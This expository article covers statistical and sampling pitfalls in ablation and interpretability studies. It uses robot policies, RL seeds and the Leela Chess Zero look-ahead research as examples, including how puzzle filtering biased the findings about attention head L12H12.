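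A test with hundreds of episodes can cover very few levels. Grant and colleagues tested a policy called SmolVLA without its written instruction on one set of ten tasks, and it failed in all 500 episodes. They ran each task 50 times from the same starting state, so the test covered only ten layouts. If the 500 episodes were independent draws from the population of layouts, the true success rate would probably be below 0.6%. With ten, a policy could succeed on a quarter of all layouts and still have more than a 5% chance of failing on every layout tested.

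The number of seeds often matters most when the claim is about a kind of network. Suppose a study tests S trained networks, each on L levels of its own with E episodes per level. The variance of the average ablation effect is

Var = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(level)/(SL) + σ²(episode)/(SLE)

Suppose the effect of an ablation varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between training seeds, 30 between levels and 40 between episodes. Testing one network on 1,000 levels, with one episode each, estimates the average effect over networks with a standard error of 10 points. Testing five networks on 100 levels each takes half as many episodes and reduces the standard error to 5 points. If the claim is only about one particular network, variation between seeds doesn't matter, and testing that network on 1,000 levels gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

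Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". They note that networks trained from different seeds can perform alike on familiar inputs but behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which ablation often creates.

Results can vary even more between architectures. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any single layer of a policy called X-VLA reduced its success rate to zero, while zeroing one layer in the part of SmolVLA that generates movements lowered its average success rate on one set of tasks only from 74.8% to 71.0%. A conclusion such as "robot policies can't work without all their layers" would therefore depend on which policy the researcher tested.

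### Intervals from a few training runs

Training takes a lot of compute, so most studies use few random seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that three to ten training runs are usual. To see how misleading this is, they trained five learning algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and compared the results. Comparing algorithms reliably by median score took about 50 to 100 runs. Fixing the random seeds doesn't help, because the result might not hold with other seeds.

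Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for small numbers of runs:

- **Stratified bootstrap.** Resample the runs separately within each game, so that every game keeps its number of runs. This worked well from about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow.
- **Interquartile mean.** Put the scores from all runs and games together, discard the highest and lowest quarters and average the rest. One exceptional score then has little influence, and the interval is narrower than for the median.
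- **Performance profile.** For each score τ, plot the share of runs that exceed it, averaged over games. Unlike a single average, this shows whether a method does moderately well everywhere or very well in a few games.

The interquartile mean can hide the result that an ablation is meant to find. Suppose an agent scores 1 on each of ten tasks, and an ablation reduces its score to 0 on two of them. The interquartile mean stays at 1, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which includes both zeros. Researchers should always report the results for each task alongside the interquartile mean.

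Resampling within each task also assumes that a separate agent was trained for each task, as in the Atari experiments. If one network performs all the tasks, its scores across tasks are related, so researchers should resample whole networks.

Identifying the same component in another network is also harder. Channel 17 in one trained network has no particular relation to channel 17 in another. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing components that they can apply to every network without looking at the ablation results. The automatic labelling method that Taufeeque and colleagues used on their four extra networks could serve as such a rule, although its labels only partly matched the handmade ones on the original network.

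With those labels, they could clear the path channels in all five networks and treat each network's drop in solve rate as one observation. Suppose the drops were 60, 52, 58, 45 and 65 points. The mean is 56 and the standard error is 3.4. With five observations, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples, so it runs from about 46 to 66 points. With only three networks, it would extend 4.30 standard errors each way. Five networks would be enough to establish a drop this large for networks trained in this way, if the drops varied no more than in this example.

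## Look-ahead in a chess network and the puzzles used to test it

The situations researchers choose for testing an agent can also determine what a component seems to do. For example, three studies of one chess network looked for the same ability in different sets of positions and reached different conclusions.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that uses a neural network to guide a tree search through many possible sequences of moves. The three studies examine the policy network without the search. This network gives a probability for every legal move in a position. It is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a sequence, much as a language model treats tokens. It learned to predict the results of searches in games that an earlier version had played against itself. Without search, a slightly smaller network of this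 kind has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The network might play this well by recognizing patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. It might also look ahead, which means choosing a move by working out what could follow it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead with puzzles that have a single winning move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

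### One attention entry out of 4,096

Each head has 4,096 (64 × 64) attention entries, one for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example).

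They then set that one entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

An average would have hidden this. If zeroing an entry lowers the log odds by 2 in a tenth of puzzles and does nothing in the rest, the mean drop is 0.2, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 45%. An entry that lowers the log odds by 0.2 in every puzzle has the same mean but would rarely change a move. Jenner and colleagues therefore sorted the puzzles by effect and plotted the whole distribution. A test on 20 random puzzles would also have a 12% chance of including none of the affected puzzles in this example.

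In another test, they patched the third move's target square in layer 10, which lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most influential square outside the few they expected to matter. They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in some positions.

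### What the filter kept

The positions came from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Jenner and colleagues discarded any puzzle that a much smaller network could solve, because recognizing simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also discarded those that Leela failed, because they would have no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line of play. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

This filter is reasonable for showing that the network looks ahead in at least some positions. That requires only well-controlled cases, and it makes sense to search where they are likely to be. Jenner and colleagues set the cut-offs by looking at puzzles, not by checking which cut-offs gave the best results. The filtered set can't show how often the network looks ahead, however many puzzles it contains, because they were chosen as likely cases of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues state that they do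 not claim the network looks ahead in every position.

The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles it kept, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The filter was therefore about 5.5 times as likely to keep a puzzle of this kind as any other.

Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. Most effects were weaker where the targets differ, but in the same direction. The exception was the head L12H12. Where the targets differ, zeroing its other 4,095 entries did more harm than zeroing the single entry, which reverses the paper's most striking result. They suggest that the head may do something else in those positions. They also checked whether it sends the information to the second move's target instead, and that effect was even smaller.

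Reweighting the groups would correct only part of the bias. If the single entry matters in 12% of shared-target puzzles and 2% of the others, reweighting the filtered set to match the original mix would lower the overall rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. But the filter also selected the harder puzzles within each group, so even 6.7% might be too high for the original collection.

### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

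Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles more finely. Each digit in a label stands for a move's target square, and a repeated digit means a repeated square, so the knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle. These are the results of patching single heads:

| Label | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and play continues elsewhere | L12H12 |
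| 111 | All three moves go to one square | Two heads in layer 11 |
| 122 | The third move captures the piece that replied | None |
| 123 | All three moves go to different squares | None |

L12H12 therefore stood out in the original study partly because the filter had kept so many puzzles of the 112 type. This head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate.

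The network may still look ahead in the 123 puzzles that lack an important head. Patching the third move's target square still had a moderate effect in those puzzles, so several heads may each do part of the look-ahead.

The broader claim held up better than the claim about one head. In most groups of five-move puzzles, the fifth move's target square also affected the network's choice of first move. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles and barely detectable in 11233. The seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz proposes that the network responds to the arrangement of squares, regardless of which moves they belong to. Under this rule, a future move matters most when the two moves before it share a square and least when it lands on the square of the reply just before it. The rule fits most groups,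 but Cruz derived it from the same puzzles, so new puzzles would test it better.

Cruz also looked for puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves, and found 609 among about 4 million. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network favour the other line. This suggests that the network can evaluate two lines at once, at least in positions chosen because they have two. Cruz acknowledges that none of these experiments can definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

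The important heads can also change with playing strength. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) ablated every head in Maia-3, a network that takes a skill rating as an input, at ratings from 700 to 2,500. At higher ratings, the important heads were deeper in the network, and this shift was especially large for knight forks. A test at only one rating, or without forks, would miss much of the shift.

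### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that the network solves. In those puzzles, look-ahead and the final output always favour the same move, so the results can't show whether look-ahead determines the move or is one of several influences that happen to favour it.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read out a move at every layer by zeroing everything that later layers add. Their first version, from August 2025, reported that playing strength rises with depth, but that the network often has the right move at some layer and then drops it. In a revision from late 2026, they examined 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They applied nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, but chose puzzles in which the right move comes top at an intermediate layer and not in the output.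 (They and Cruz give slightly stricter cut-offs for the original filter than the original paper does.)

A right move at an intermediate layer doesn't prove look-ahead. The 15 read-outs before the final one give many chances to find the right move by luck. The earlier layers also favour aggressive moves, and in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square did more harm than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. The criterion is probably easy to meet, since patching most squares has little effect.

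The ablations are more convincing. In 2,068 of these puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top just before the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues zeroed attention entries and checked whether the right move stayed there:

| Entries set to zero | Puzzles in which the right move lost first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
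| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

The second row is a better-matched control than the third, because it also removes a single entry. The last row shows that another head partly makes up for the loss of the first, so 29.9% understates how often these moves depend on look-ahead.

### What overrides the right move

In the forgotten puzzles, the network usually replaces the winning move with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias the network toward safe play. They used 10,000 positions from games between chess engines to find the direction in the network's activity that favours moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activity at layer 13 in the opposite direction.

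They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but lost 129 that it had solved before. At the same strength, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were outside the general set and so had played no part in choosing the strength. Because the network had failed all of these forgotten puzzles, they could show only gains, so it is just as important to count the 129 losses on the general set. On that set, the push also did much better than pushes in random directions.

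The experiment shows that reducing the network's emphasis on safety often restores the right move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show exactly how the late layers suppress that move. The same intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it must do more than restore moves that the network had ranked first at an earlier layer.

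A mistake in the training objective is an unlikely explanation. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead strongly affects the output in puzzles that the network solves. In the forgotten puzzles, the same information is present and still raises the probability of the right move, but the network plays a different one. This suggests that the network computes look-ahead and sometimes overrides it. The earlier measurements still stand, but they don't show that look-ahead always determines the move. More puzzles of the original kind could not have revealed the override, because the filter had removed every puzzle in which it led the network to play the wrong move.

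Choosing only failures introduces a bias of its own. The read-out just before the last layer amounts to ablating that layer, and Sandmann and colleagues report how often each version plays the right first move. The bottom row combines their figures:

| Puzzles | Full network | Last layer ablated | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,601 solved | 100% | 76.7% | −23.3 |
| 8,648 forgotten | 0% | 43.7% | +43.7 |
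| Both sets | 73.2% | 67.9% | −5.3 |

The last layer looks essential in the first row and harmful in the second. Both changes could only go in the direction they did, because the puzzles were sorted into sets by the full network's answers. The second row also shows that in more than half of the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already dropped from first place before the last layer.

### Measuring look-ahead in ordinary play

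None of these sets can show how much look-ahead contributes to an ordinary game. Even the unfiltered Lichess puzzles are unusual, since each has one winning move. A study of ordinary play would have to begin with positions from whole games. The 10,000 engine-game positions that Sandmann and colleagues used for steering could be a starting point for claims about games between strong engines, but claims about human games should be tested on positions from human games.

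The measurement would also have to change, because many ordinary positions have several good moves and no official solution. One workable procedure would be:

1. Let the network choose a move, a reply and a third move, and note the target squares.
2. Zero the entries that carry information from the third move's target to the first move's, in L12H12 and in the heads that can stand in for it.
3. Record whether the network's preferred move changes, and how much worse the new move is according to a strong engine.
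4. Repeat with the strongest other entry in each of those heads as a control.

To estimate how often these look-ahead entries determine the move, one would take the share of positions in which the move changes and subtract the share in the control. If the move changed in 3% of 10,000 positions, each from a different game, the standard error of that share would be about 0.17 points. Results should be reported separately for sacrifices, checkmates and quiet positions.

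The study should also avoid dropping positions that are awkward to test. Patching needs a suitable altered board and target squares that don't overlap, and these requirements removed 35% of the forgotten puzzles and 49% of the solved ones. Zeroing attention entries needs no altered board, so it could cover more positions. The procedure can't separate the first and third moves when they have the same target square, and the report should give the percentage of positions where this happens.

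The last step would be to play full games between the intact network and a copy with these entries zeroed at every move, to measure how much the changed moves weaken its play.
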